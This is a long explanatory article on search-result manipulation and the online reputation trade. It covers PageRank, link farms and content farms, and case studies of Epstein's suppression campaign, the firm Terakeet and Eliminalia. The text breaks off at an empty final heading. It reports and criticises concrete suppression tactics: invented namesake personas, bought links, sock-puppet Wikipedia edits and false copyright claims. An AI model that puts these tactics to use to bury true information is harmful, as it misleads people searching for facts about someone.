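# AI-Generated Pages in Search Results: Buried Coverage, Reputation Management and Trust in Online Information

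## How search results are manipulated and what reputation firms sell

A search engine answers a query with a results page, a ranked list of usually about ten links. When the query is the name of a person or company, that list is often the first thing an employer, customer or journalist reads about them. Online reputation management firms change the list for clients, mostly by publishing favorable pages that rank above unfavorable ones. The business is about twenty years old, and for most of that time people had to write each page. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such pages at almost no cost. Generated pages, whose text comes wholly or mostly from a model, are now common on the web.

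It is well documented that generated pages are flooding the web. There is less evidence that they have buried bad press about particular clients, because showing that requires a record of search rankings before and after the pages appeared and a way to rule out other causes. Discussions of this subject tend to conflate the two claims. Burying bad press is older than generative AI and depends on how search engines rank pages.

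### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google's search engine works in three stages. Programs called crawlers download pages, finding new ones largely by following links from pages they have already visited. Google then analyses each page and adds it to the search index, from which it draws all its results. When someone types a query, software finds the matching pages and ranks them. The index resembles the one at the back of a book. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Brin and Page introduced Google, describes a table that lists, for every word, the pages that contain it, along with the word's position and approximate font size.

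Google does not promise to crawl, index or show any page, so a page can be dropped at any of these stages. It also does not accept payment for a higher rank, though it sells advertisements separately. Anyone who wants a page to rank higher therefore has to change something that the ranking software measures. This is called search engine optimization (SEO), and much of it is harmless, such as writing clear headings and making pages load quickly.

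The software measures hundreds of things, and four matter most here. The simplest is a page's wording, which its writer controls completely. According to Google's *How results are automatically generated*, the most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the same keywords as the query.

Links are harder to fake, at least in principle, because they come from other people's sites. PageRank, the method that set Google apart from its early rivals, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. Brin and Page define the score of a page A, to which pages T1 to Tn link, as

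PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor that they usually set to 0.85. The picture behind the formula is a surfer who clicks on links at random, gets bored now and then, and starts again on some random page.

A manipulator can raise a page's PageRank by making a great many bad pages that link to it or by getting a few links from good ones, and people have done both on a large scale. A page to which nobody links scores 0.15. If its only outgoing link points to page A, it adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to A's score. A hundred such pages lift A from 0.15 to 12.9. A single link from a page with a score of 50 and twenty outgoing links adds about 2.1, about as much as seventeen of the bad pages. Google says that PageRank has changed a great deal since 1998 but is still part of its core ranking systems.

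The third signal is the standing of the site. Google ranks individual pages but also uses signals about whole sites, so a thin article can rank higher on an established newspaper's site than it would on a week-old site. Standing takes years to earn, but one can buy it by acquiring an old domain or paying for a sponsored article on an established site. Freshness, the fourth signal, counts for queries where people expect news, and anyone can supply it by publishing a new page.

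Two other rules have shaped the reputation trade more than any of these. Google generally shows no more than two listings from one site among the top results, and it hides near-identical pages. A client therefore cannot fill the first page from a single website or with copies of the same biography. Filling it requires different texts on different sites, and language models have made those texts cheap to produce.

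### Keyword stuffing, link farms and Google bombs

People have manipulated search results since web search began. In 1998, Brin and Page complained of "numerous companies which specialize in manipulating search engines for profit". The usual method then was keyword stuffing, which meant repeating popular search terms on a page, often in text of the same colour as the background so that only the software would read them. Brin and Page wrote that search engines could also make little use of hidden descriptive labels, because people abused any text that the reader did not see.

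Ranking pages by links was meant to help limit manipulation. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) described a personalised version of the method as virtually immune to commercial manipulation. It acknowledged that people might buy links on important sites, but said this seemed well under control "since it costs money". People bought links anyway, and others built link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another and to whoever pays. By 2005 there was a research workshop on the problem, AIRWeb, with eight papers on subjects such as link spam, blog spam and the reverse engineering of ranking algorithms. Google's main response to link spam, the Penguin update, came only in 2012 and affected about 3% of English-language queries.

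Google bombs were pranks that manipulated search results through links. Google counts the clickable text of a link as a description of the page it points to, so if enough people link to a page with the same phrase, the page can rank for that phrase even if it doesn't contain it. In 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes recruited other bloggers to make a friend's website the top result for "talentless hack". Later in the decade a search for "miserable failure" led to the official biography of President George W. Bush. In *A quick word about Googlebombs*, Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced an algorithm that made these searches mostly return articles about the pranks instead of the pages the pranks had targeted. They counted fewer than a hundred well-known cases and had not thought the matter urgent, but Google acted because people took the results for its own opinion.

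The explanation for why Google bombs worked still applies, although the technique itself no longer works. Google bombs almost never succeeded on common queries because they needed a phrase with few relevant pages. Researchers now call such a query a data void, and a private person's name is very often one. A surgeon or a small builder may be mentioned on only fifteen pages across the whole web, none with many links, so a modest new page can rank well.

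### Content farms and Panda

The next wave of cheap pages came from content farms and targeted no one in particular. Content farms publish large numbers of pages to attract search traffic and earn money from the advertisements beside them. The best known was Demand Media, a Californian company that started in 2006 and owned the how-to site eHow. Its software analysed search queries, estimated how much advertising revenue an article on each topic would earn over several years, and offered the profitable topics to freelancers. In a filing for its stock offering, the company projected a return of $1.58 on every dollar it had spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008.

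After *The Miami Herald* laid him off, the reporter Nicholas Spangler signed up to write for the company and described the work in Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010). On most days he could choose from some 270,000 topics, most of which paid between $3 and $15. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and earned him $15. He spoke to no doctors and relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company. He wrote another, on lawnmower recalls, in about twenty minutes. One assigned topic was how to set up a pony ride without ponies, and an editor rejected his suggestion to rent some. He earned $360 for more than forty hours of work. Another writer, whom the company put forward as one of its best, had published around 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour when she pushed herself.

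Demand Media was publishing more than 5,000 pieces a day, or nearly two million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reports a network of more than 7,000 writers and pay of $10 to $20 per piece, while Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, puts the average at $15 to $20. More than a decade before ChatGPT, then, an original page of passable English typically cost $20 or less.

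Google responded on 24 February 2011 with a change, soon nicknamed Panda after one of its engineers, that lowered the rank of sites with little value for users or with text copied from elsewhere (*Finding more high-quality sites in search*, 2011). The change, at first limited to the United States, noticeably altered the results for 11.8% of queries. As a check, Google compared the demoted sites with those that users had blocked through a browser extension, and found that the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. That is decent evidence that Panda demoted sites users disliked, though people who install a blocking extension are unlikely to be representative of all users. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users everywhere and added new signals, which affected about another 2% of American queries.

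Demand Media initially said it had seen no material net effect, according to eWeek's *Google Algorithm Change Targets Content Farms*. Traffic figures for the first few weeks are consistent with that. The Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that eHow peaked at 70.5 million American visitors in March 2011, after the first round of Google's changes, before falling to 46.3 million by September 2013. The April round seems to have caused the decline. Visitors to the company's sites fell by about a quarter between January and July 2011, and its share price dropped from $24.57 in March to $5.62 in October.

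Writers then had less work. Demand Media had once had a backlog of 150,000 open assignments on a single day, but by November 2011 its freelancers were telling Mangalindan of 500 new ones a day, and sometimes 150. The company halved its spending on cheap articles, removed thousands of redundant ones and moved towards video. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2011 was still higher than a year before, but this is weak evidence of how the content farm was doing, since the company also ran one of the world's largest domain-name registries. By the end of 2013 its market value had fallen to roughly a quarter of its peak of more than $2 billion, according to TheDomains' *Variety.com Publishes Epic Fail* (2013). Yahoo closed its own content farm, the former Associated Content, in 2014.

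So a search engine can beat mass-produced pages, given time and a willingness to change the results for one query in eight. But Panda worked against an operator that needed millions of publicly visible pages to draw traffic from millions of queries. A reputation campaign targets one query, the client's name, and may need only a dozen pages, which leaves such a filter much less to detect. The spam rules Google introduced in 2024 may have the same weakness, because they also treat mass production as the sign of abuse.

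### The reputation trade

ReputationDefender, which Michael Fertik founded in California in 2006, was among the first companies to sell this service to the general public. At first, its staff looked for unwelcome pages about a client and wrote polite letters asking the people who ran the sites to take them down. Two months after its founding, the company took on the family of Nikki Catsouras, an eighteen-year-old who had died in a car crash. Photographs of the scene had leaked from the police and spread online. The company got them removed from about 300 of some 400 websites and called the rest an unwinnable battle.

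The letters rarely got material removed from an established newspaper, and never from a court archive. Fertik's company said that it did not try to take down genuinely newsworthy material. But wealthy clients were likely to have just that kind of problem, and for them the industry offered to leave the article up and place other pages above it in search results. By 2007 ReputationDefender had a $10,000 service for executives. It renamed itself Reputation.com in 2011, shifted towards helping businesses with their customer reviews, and sold its consumer business in 2018. Norton, the security-software company, bought that business in 2021. By then the field had many smaller firms. The consultant Andy Beal told BuzzFeed News that most reputation projects come down to using SEO to push negative pages further down.

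### Suppression and removal

Suppression means pushing an unwelcome page down the search results by getting other pages to rank above it, while it stays online. Removal means getting the page taken offline or out of the search index. For example, an invented client, a roofer named Owen Tarrow, has three hostile pages among the ten results on the first page of a search for his name: a newspaper report of a fine (second), a customer's complaint (fourth) and a forum thread (seventh). The other seven results include his own site, a trade directory and a page about a football player with the same name.

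To suppress all three, a firm needs ten other pages above the newspaper report. Seven exist already, but six of them rank below the report, so the firm must move those six above it along with at least three new ones. Each new page has to come from a site that Google will list separately, and has to say something different from the rest. If this works, the hostile pages stay online but drop to eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth place. Searchers can still find them by turning to the second page or typing "Owen Tarrow fine", but clicks fall steeply with rank and most people will do neither. The effect may also wear off, because a new article about the fine would compete for the same places with the advantage of being recent.

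Removal works one page at a time and requires someone's consent or a legal ground. If the customer withdraws the complaint, the eleventh result moves onto the first page, and the newspaper report is still at number two. Tarrow can ask the editor to take the report down, but the editor will probably refuse because it is true. He might get a court order if it were defamatory, or send a takedown notice if it used his photographs without permission. When neither applies, some firms have cheated. In 2016 reporters described 25 American court cases with similar wording. In at least fifteen of them, the defendant's address was false. The supposed defendant agreed at once to an injunction, which gave the reputation firm an order to show Google. Eliminalia, a Spanish firm, used false copyright claims. When Google receives many valid copyright notices about one site, it can also demote the site's other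 pages.

Europeans can also ask Google to remove pages from the results for their name. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint by Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. A Google search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property for social security debts. The court let the notices stay in the newspaper's archive but held that Google had to drop them from the results for his name. People may demand this when the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in it outweighs their claim, for instance because they have a role in public life. This is the narrowest kind of removal, because the page stays online and other search terms still lead to it. Google decides on each request first, and anyone it refuses can go to a data protection authority or a court.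 In 2019 the same court held that European law does not oblige Google to delist worldwide, and the United States has no general right of this kind. If Tarrow lived in Spain, he would have a fair chance of delisting a fifteen-year-old fine, but little chance with one from last spring while his roofing business is still operating.

### Invented experts

The BuzzFeed News investigation, from about 2019, shows how people suppressed search results by hand. In 2018 a court sentenced Adrian Rubin of Philadelphia to three years in prison over a payday-loan scam, and his sons Blake and Chase received similar terms for an illegal telemarketing business that sold worthless credit cards. Soon afterwards, online personas with the same names began to appear. BuzzFeed News counted ten for the three men, all apparently fake. One was Dr. Adrian Rubin, a climatologist with thirty years' experience, whose page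 carried stock photographs of two different women. Another Adrian Rubin, a creative director, was pictured as white on his website and Asian on Twitter. The personas gave interviews, issued press releases and offered scholarships, which got Chase Rubin's name, with links, onto the financial aid pages of two real universities.

Reputation firms offered scholarships because they understood that links from university sites, which have high standing, help a page rank in search results. A prize of $500 or $1,000 was a cheap way to get such a link, and some firms never paid the prize. Other links came from networks of sites that existed to sell them. One consultant said he or she had more than 50 sites with a few associates and access to 500 more. *The Frisky*, once a popular women's magazine site, had passed to a Serbian music producer who sold posts on it for about $130.

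Ian Leaf's personas were bolder. In 2005, a British court found Leaf guilty of thirteen counts of fraud that cost taxpayers more than $50 million. Online, he became "the Fraud Watcher", a consultant who protected businesses from fraudsters. A book under his name had a title about starting an "HFC" business at home. In the book, HFC stood for high fashion clothing, but the real Leaf had been involved with a company called Home Funding Corporation, so people searching for the company's initials might find the book.

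BuzzFeed News traced both sets of personas to Brandon Hopkins, the owner of two reputation firms, through domain registrations, shared security certificates and the scholarships' application forms. Hopkins called invented personas "a very normal thing" and generally the client's idea, but would not admit to any part in these. There is strong evidence that somebody built the personas, but weaker evidence that they worked. BuzzFeed News reported that the campaign influenced Leaf's search results, and that such campaigns can push unwanted results off the top pages if the client keeps paying. For the Rubins, it predicted only that their crimes might well be out of the top results by the time they left prison in 2021. It did not report how the hostile pages ranked before and after the campaigns.

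### The case for the trade and the case against it

Some clients of reputation firms deserve help. A false accusation can stay at the top of a results page for years, on a site whose owner is anonymous or abroad, and a lawsuit may cost more than the victim has. In the United States, some websites republish police mugshots, including those of people who were never convicted, and charge to remove them. Google demotes sites with what it calls "exploitative removal practices". A shoplifting conviction at nineteen, which people would once have forgotten, can now come up before every job interview. Even the BuzzFeed News investigation includes sympathetic cases. One couple had built new online identities for themselves after an arrest for cocaine possession that did not lead to a conviction. Another client was facing death threats over past work involving the US government, and an FBI agent confirmed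 that the threats were credible. The firm Link Builders invented a persona to confuse the search results for that client's name.

Defenders also argue that suppression, done honestly, is only more speech, because the client publishes true things, the critic's page stays up, and nobody has a right to a high ranking on Google. Beal agrees and insists that the positive pages must be based on good things the client is actually doing.

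Suppression works equally well on true information, and the people it harms never learn that it has harmed them. Adrian Rubin had already served time for tax evasion when he went into payday loans, soon after his release in 1997. A borrower or business partner who looked him up in the following years had good reason to want to know about that first prison sentence. Beal's condition does not fully solve this problem, since ten honest pages about a man's charity work hide his fraud conviction as effectively as ten pages about invented climatologists would.

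Under the European rule, a client has to give reasons, and someone he isn't paying can weigh them against the public's interest. Suppression involves no such review. A wrongly accused teacher and a convicted fraudster can buy the same service, and the fraudster is more likely to be able to afford it. Even when a client has a good cause, the firm's methods can be dishonest. Link Builders later used a site belonging to the persona it had created for the threatened client to place articles for other clients and promote male enhancement supplements. It also set up a scholarship in the persona's name and never paid it out.

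## Two reputation campaigns documented in internal records: Jeffrey Epstein and Terakeet

Reputation firms rarely talk about their clients, so reporters usually have to reconstruct a campaign from the pages it leaves online, as BuzzFeed News did with the invented climatologist. In 2026, The New York Times published two reports based on internal records. *Inside Jeffrey Epstein's push to cleanse his past online* (Hsu and Bensinger, 2026), published in March, describes how the financier tried to hide his conviction for sex crimes. It is based on thousands of pages of emails and financial records released by the US Justice Department. In May, Robert Draper wrote about Terakeet, an expensive reputation firm in Syracuse, New York. His report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *How a secretive firm tried (and failed)*, draws on internal documents, recordings of company meetings and interviews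 with 20 current and former employees, who spoke anonymously because Terakeet makes its staff sign nondisclosure agreements.

Together, the two reports cover four people with unwelcome search results: Epstein, an ambassador, a billionaire and a bank's top lawyer. The ambassador and the billionaire paid for campaigns that worked.

### Epstein's websites, namesakes and articles

Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 and had been out of jail for about a year by September 2010. That month, an acquaintance named Al Seckel emailed him an offer to make the bad search results for his name "basically disappear". Epstein accepted in under two hours. Seckel called himself an expert on optical illusions, and his partner was an older sister of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's longtime associate. Seckel soon brought in Mike Keesling, a search optimization specialist from California.

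Seckel counted more than 75 pages of "derogatory material" on Google alone, or about 750 links if he meant results pages. The team set out to clear only the first page of results, so it did not have to outrank most of those links. Seckel told Epstein that there was not one good reference to him anywhere on the web, so the team had no favorable pages to start with.

The team therefore set up its own sites, jeffreyepstein.org, jeffreyepstein.net and jeffreyepsteinfoundation.com, with material about Epstein's interest in science and philanthropy. He also ended up with accounts on Blogspot, LinkedIn, Myspace, Pinterest and Vimeo. Spreading the pages across services got around Google's usual limit of two listings per site.

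In a simpler trick, the team tried to raise the ranking of pages about a former chief financial officer of Oracle and a hair transplant doctor, both named Jeffrey Epstein. Such a page can take a place in search results that a crime report would otherwise hold, and nobody has to persuade readers or lie about the client. The team also invented a namesake, whom its emails called "a pseudo Jeffrey Epstein", and gave him a sports website. The Rubins' climatologist served the same purpose about eight years later.

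Each of these pages needed different text. Seckel warned that the "spam sites", as he called them, must not look forced. Writers in the Philippines rewrote the copy hundreds of times. The pages also needed original links. Seckel called all this "laborious work", according to Hsu and Bensinger.

New websites have little standing with search engines, so the team also sought coverage on established ones. It placed flattering articles in HuffPost and Forbes, which regularly published outside contributors at the time. The articles did not mention that Epstein was a registered sex offender, and the team tracked whether they displaced stories about his crimes in Google's rankings. Forbes told the Times that it knew of one such article, from 2013, which it removed in 2019 for failing to meet its editorial standards. HuffPost said that contributors to its unpaid platform, since closed, had worked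 independently of its editors.

In 2013 the campaign also tried removal. Tani (2026), in *New emails show how Epstein used the media to rehab his reputation*, reported for the news site Semafor that a representative of Epstein's foundation asked Business Insider to take down or swap his mugshot, arguing that old bad press was hurting the foundation's support for medical research. An editor swapped the picture and, when it kept appearing in Google searches, spoke to the site's technical staff to make sure it was gone. The campaign needed only one cooperative editor for this and created no new pages. Henry Blodget, who founded the publication, says he has no memory of the decision and points to the hundreds of tough stories it ran about Epstein. Tani also found an email in which a consultant boasted of pushing down a New York Post story, but a boast to a paying client is weak evidence that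 the effort worked.

### Epstein and the Wikipedia editors

A person's Wikipedia article usually ranks near the top of search results for their name, and almost anyone can edit it. In autumn 2010, Epstein's article mentioned his crimes in its first section and carried his mugshot. By November, Seckel reported that he had put in a more flattering photograph, captioned "American financier and philanthropist". His team had also removed links to graphic accounts of the crimes and added long passages about philanthropy. In December, he told Epstein that the entry was "pretty tame" and called this "a big success".

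The team's changes to Epstein's Wikipedia article did not last. Seckel counted 27 volunteer editors who were watching the article and reversing the changes, often within 15 minutes. Keesling called Wikipedia "an ongoing effort and battle." The team used sock puppets, fake accounts that hide who is editing, and tried to disrupt administrators' accounts by hacking them. Wikipedia's editors eventually blocked several of the team's accounts, and the article mentioned Epstein's crimes again.

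Juda Engelmayer, a crisis publicist who has represented Harvey Weinstein, told Hsu and Bensinger that every client wants their Wikipedia page changed and that it is "the hardest one to do". Bill Beutler, whose firm works on Wikipedia entries for companies including the Times, said that people who follow the rules propose their edits openly and tell customers not to expect miracles. Since 2014, the site's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them.

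### What Epstein paid

Epstein hired one contractor after another and complained about nearly all of them.

| When | Who | Price | Verdict on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2010 | Al Seckel | No fee, but he asked for $20,000 for a "hacking" team | "we have failed big time" (Epstein, within weeks) |
| From about 2010 | Mike Keesling | At least $22,500, entered in the accounts as "gifts" | No separate verdict reported |
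| February 2012 | Integrity Defenders | $2,499 for an "advanced package" | "appear worse than last month" (Epstein, mid-March) |
| Later in 2012 | Reputation Changer | $12,500 for a one-month trial | Epstein dissatisfied after four months; his accountant wondered whether the firm was promoting bad articles to keep the work |
| From July 2013 | Tyler Shears | Nearly $51,000 billed over seven months | "Results still very bad" (Epstein, in 2014) |

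Excluding the $20,000, the sums total about $88,000 over roughly four years. Reputation specialists told the Times that the fees Epstein complained about were modest. Shears, the last on the list, had asked for as much as $15,000 in advance, plus $125 an hour and expenses. At that rate, $51,000 would cover at most about 400 hours, or 13 a week. He later offered to lower his fee to as little as $1,000 a month if Epstein would meet him in person.

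Epstein's complaints are a poor measure of the results he got. He declared failure within weeks, though reputation work can take years, and he was haggling over the bills. Shears did get the mugshot off Wikipedia, push hostile links down on several search engines and secure favorable articles. Other customers complained too. Reputation Changer had promised Epstein that it would "flood the first four pages of Google, Bing and Yahoo". In 2014, after the firm had become Brand.com, Seattle's electric utility asked it to refund $17,500 because a critical story about the utility's chief executive still ranked high. The firm filed for bankruptcy a year later. Hsu and Bensinger could not reach it or Integrity Defenders for comment.

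The campaign never cleared Epstein's search results of damaging coverage, but it may have influenced some of the people who looked him up. The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted $750,000 from him between 2012 and 2017. Investigators commissioned by the university later said that edits to his Wikipedia article, which could be read as weakening the allegations, may have influenced that decision. The model Naomi Campbell said through her lawyer that she did not know he was a registered sex offender until his arrest in 2019. She has an obvious interest in saying so, while the investigators had less reason to slant their account.

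### Terakeet's successes

Terakeet started in ordinary SEO, bringing traffic to clients' websites, and worked on the presidential campaigns of Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. Its clients have included MetLife, Walmart and Disney. Many of the big companies mainly wanted to strengthen their brands, while the firm puts those with bad press in its "reputation" category. People familiar with the business told Draper that most clients can expect to pay $5 million to $10 million a year. Sam Michelson, who runs the rival firm Five Blocks, said his own fees were high, "but nothing like that". The Times talked to Terakeet in 2025 about countering online attacks on Times employees but decided not to hire the firm.

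Yousef al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington, wanted to bury a 2017 article in the Intercept, an American news site, that reported he once had ties to sex workers and traffickers. Terakeet began working for the UAE in July 2019, according to its filings as a foreign agent. Its account manager moved to Washington for more than a year so that he and the ambassador could talk in person and leave no emails.

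Terakeet first created a personal web page for al-Otaiba. Its writers then wrote several distinct profiles emphasizing his leadership and supplied them to institutions he had real connections to, such as the Milken Institute, the Special Olympics and Harvard's Kennedy School. Another profile went to the Marque, a directory that charges up to $4,000 a year for a listing. The profiles linked to favorable blog posts about the UAE, also written by Terakeet's staff. Draper writes that these links pushed the profiles up the search results. Under PageRank, a link helps the page it points to, so the links should have helped the blog posts more than the profiles, unless the posts linked back.

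By 2023 the Intercept's article had fallen to the second results page, and by May 2026 most users would find it on the fifth. The UAE paid Terakeet more than $6 million from 2020 through 2022, though some of this may have paid for tourism promotion, which made up much of the firm's work for the country.

Terakeet had a harder fact to hide for Robert F. Smith, who runs the investment firm Vista Equity Partners. In 2019, Smith promised about 400 Morehouse College graduates that he would pay off their student loans, and he did. The next year, he signed an agreement with the Justice Department in which he admitted to illegally concealing income and evading taxes from 2000 to 2015, and avoided prosecution. Terakeet took over his websites and social media accounts and built a separate site about his philanthropy. It also placed different profiles of him with organizations he was affiliated with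 or had donated to, including Carnegie Hall, the World Economic Forum and several universities.

Terakeet could not remove a 2020 Forbes story about the tax investigation, so it raised other Forbes stories, about Smith's wealth, above it in search results. Two flattering stories can fill both of Forbes's places among the top results, leaving no room for the one about the investigation. By 2023, the first 100 results for "Robert F. Smith" contained no prominent mention of the tax fraud, and the same was true for the average user in May 2026.

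This is better evidence than BuzzFeed News had for Ian Leaf or the Rubins, because Draper reports where the hostile pages ranked on two dates and spoke to people who knew the work. It doesn't prove that Terakeet caused the whole change. The Intercept's article was two years old when the firm started, and al-Otaiba was in the news for other reasons in 2020, when the UAE established relations with Israel, so newer pages would probably have overtaken the article to some extent anyway. It is harder to believe that coverage of a billionaire's admission of fifteen years of tax evasion dropped out of the first hundred results without help.

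### Kathryn Ruemmler

In early 2024 Terakeet lost its biggest client, Rocket Mortgage, which had provided more than a quarter of its revenue, and then signed Goldman Sachs. The bank's general counsel, Kathryn Ruemmler, had been White House counsel under Obama. After leaving for private practice, she had met Epstein many times, in what The Wall Street Journal described in 2023 as "dozens of meetings". At a meeting in April 2024, Terakeet's chief executive, Mac Cummings, told his staff that Ruemmler was his friend and had "done nothing wrong".

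Four of the first 20 Google results for her name mentioned Epstein. Terakeet wanted at least 24 of the first 30 results (80%) to be favorable. The 16 results that left Epstein out did not necessarily count toward that target, since a page that doesn't mention him may only be neutral. For Goldman Sachs, Terakeet rated 65% of results favorable and 12% unfavorable, which leaves 23% in between. The target also doesn't account for the order of results, so Terakeet could meet it even if unfavorable pages held the top six places, where people click most.

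Terakeet created a website and a LinkedIn page for Ruemmler, wrote several versions of her profile and looked for sites that might host them, such as those of the University of Washington and the Salzburg Global Seminar. But Goldman Sachs allows each executive only one standard biography. Its communications director, Tony Fratto, told Draper, "We just wouldn't tolerate multiple bios." That left Terakeet with little it could usefully place, and the bank restrained its work for much of 2024 and 2025. One member of the team read the research, concluded that Ruemmler had been closer to Epstein than Cummings had suggested, and quit.

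In November 2025 a congressional committee published several thousand documents from Epstein's estate, including emails in which Ruemmler called him "sweetie" and "Uncle Jeffrey". On 30 January 2026 the Justice Department released 3.5 million pages, and her name was in more than 10,000 of them. Cummings told his shaken staff that he had promised her, "We're going to fix this for you." She announced her resignation on 12 February. By May the first search result for her name was her Wikipedia article, whose opening paragraph attributed her resignation to her links to Epstein. Terakeet was still monitoring her results on the bank's account.

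Ruemmler declined to comment for Draper's article, and Smith declined through a spokesperson. Al-Otaiba confirmed only that Terakeet had worked for the UAE. Cummings declined an on-the-record interview but said in a statement that organizations "must tell their own story", since otherwise "third-party bias combined with generative AI will shape it for them". That is a reasonable argument for a company to publish a good website, but it doesn't justify using fake Wikipedia accounts, as two people with knowledge of the matter said Terakeet did for al-Otaiba.

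Exposure of the campaign then added to the bad press. On 14 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Ruemmler and to Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon. In the letter, published by the Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), they asked for the contract with Terakeet, its total cost, anything Terakeet had delivered and all communications between the two companies' staff since 2024. They also asked who had ordered the favorable pages about Ruemmler. In June, the Times's opinion section had run a guest essay based on an interview with Ruemmler, who had approached its author herself. The lawmakers asked whether she had discussed this with anyone at the bank or Terakeet. The author has written that he never had any contact with Terakeet.

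The lawmakers set a deadline of 28 July, and Goldman Sachs does not appear to have published a reply. In a three-paragraph answer to an earlier letter, the bank's deputy general counsel, Bosworth (2026), confirmed that Ruemmler would give up her posts on 30 June and stay on as an adviser until the bank appointed a successor. He did not mention Terakeet, which the lawmakers first asked about in July.

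In August another Democrat, Representative Robert Garcia, urged Goldman Sachs to cut its remaining ties with Ruemmler. Kaczynski and Steck noted in their CNN article, *House Democrat urges Goldman Sachs to cut ties with former top lawyer*, that the bank has no obligation to respond. By then Ruemmler had testified to the House Oversight Committee for more than seven hours. She called her dealings with Epstein a mistake, and her spokesperson said she had known nothing of any ongoing crimes.

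### Why two campaigns worked and two did not

The age of the coverage fits the outcomes best. Al-Otaiba's trouble came from one article and Smith's from one settled case, and little seems to have happened afterwards to make reporters return to either, so nothing pushed a page back up once Terakeet had moved it down. With Ruemmler, every release of documents and every letter from Congress produced new articles on established news sites that named both her and Epstein. A profile on a university's website cannot compete for long with recent pages from such sites that match the search terms. Epstein had some of the same trouble, since the mugshot his team wanted off Business Insider in 2013 came from a story the site had only recently run.

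It's unclear how well the work for Ruemmler was going before November 2025. Draper writes that Terakeet's grip on her reputation "began to slip" then, which implies that the company had some control over it before, but he gives no figures for her search results between April 2024 and the first release. The bank's refusal to allow several biographies may already have severely weakened the campaign.

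Resistance from editors also affected the other campaigns. Wikipedia's volunteers undid Epstein's changes in minutes. An account called Quorum816 added favorable material to al-Otaiba's article in 2020, and it stayed there until August 2021, when Wikipedia reversed the edits and suspended the account. Fewer people were presumably watching an ambassador's page than a notorious sex offender's, and editors are less likely to notice added praise than the removal of a crime from an article.

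The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has since reported that a London communications firm paid an editor to clean up its clients' Wikipedia entries. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because hardly anyone notices them. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) includes his comments. The campaigns met less resistance outside Wikipedia. An institution normally expects a donor or speaker to send in a biography, and has little reason to ask who wrote it or how many other versions exist.

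Money helps, but it cannot fully explain the different results. The UAE paid nearly seventy times the total of Epstein's known bills, but Ruemmler also had Terakeet, an expensive firm, working for her and still failed. The UAE's money partly paid for a longer campaign. Terakeet worked for al-Otaiba for more than three years before the article reached the second page of search results, whereas Epstein changed contractors whenever a few months of work disappointed him.

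Al-Otaiba and Smith also started with better material. Smith had given money to institutions whose websites already ranked well and that had a natural reason to post a page about him. Epstein's team had to build websites from nothing and get links to them. The effect of this advantage is hard to separate from the effect of money, because people who can afford Terakeet have often also donated to institutions like Carnegie Hall. Four cases are also too few to show how much each factor matters.

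### The cost of writing by hand

None of this work depended on AI. Epstein's campaign was over before language models could write a convincing page. Terakeet's work for Ruemmler began more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but Draper describes staff writers and doesn't mention generated pages. The two campaigns are evidence that suppression can work, but not that generated pages have buried anyone's bad press.

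The labor went into writing text that was different every time but still seemed to have a reason to be published. At the content farms' rate of up to $20 an article, 300 rewrites would have cost up to $6,000, more than twice the price of Integrity Defenders' package, and somebody still had to brief the writers and check that no two versions matched. Terakeet's profiles needed more care, because a person at Harvard or Carnegie Hall might read them before posting. A language model can produce either kind of text in seconds, and can even keep a news site supplied with articles without a human writer, but it cannot make the donation to Carnegie Hall or get an edit past 27 people who are watching for it.

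## Eliminalia: fake news sites and false copyright claims

Eliminalia, a reputation firm in Barcelona, ran hundreds of news sites before language models could write the articles. It copied most of them from real newspapers and mixed in short pieces that named its clients. Between 2015 and 2021 it also sent web hosts and search engines more than 2,000 false copyright claims against pages its clients disliked. In its contracts, it promised to make unwanted content "disappear forever" or, failing that, to push it down to the third page of search results.

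### The leaked records

The details come from nearly 50,000 internal documents that reached Forbidden Stories, a Paris nonprofit that continues the work of murdered and threatened reporters. It shared them with some 30 news organizations, which published their findings in February 2023. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) describes about 1,500 current and former clients in 50 countries. According to The Washington Post's *Leaked files reveal reputation-management firm’s deceptive tactics*, two-thirds of them were individuals, and most clients paid several thousand dollars. Under one 2018 contract, targeting a single page cost €550.

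Some clients were ordinary people with malicious material about them online. Others appear in *Eliminalia* (2023), an article by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative reporters. José Mestre, whom a court had sentenced for heading a cocaine network in Barcelona, paid just over €30,000. The former co-owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra paid almost €245,000 to remove articles about money-laundering investigations into the bank, though their lawyer said they would never have employed a company that used unethical tactics. Pedro Haces Barba, a Mexican union leader, paid €110,000 and wanted roughly 300 articles removed, or about €370 per article. Another client was a doctor guilty of homicide who had reportedly run a torture center under Chile's dictatorship.

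Eliminalia answered none of the reporters' questions. Its lawyers wrote that many of them concerned business secrets, that most showed "a partial and dishonorable approach", and that a week was too short to reply. Forbidden Stories gave the firm a second week but received no reply. By then the company had renamed itself iData Protection, though an employee at the Barcelona office told two visiting reporters that "we belong to Eliminalia". The company reported revenue of just over €2.5 million for 2020 and 2021 combined, about what one Terakeet client pays in three to six months.

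### K-pop and a surveillance company

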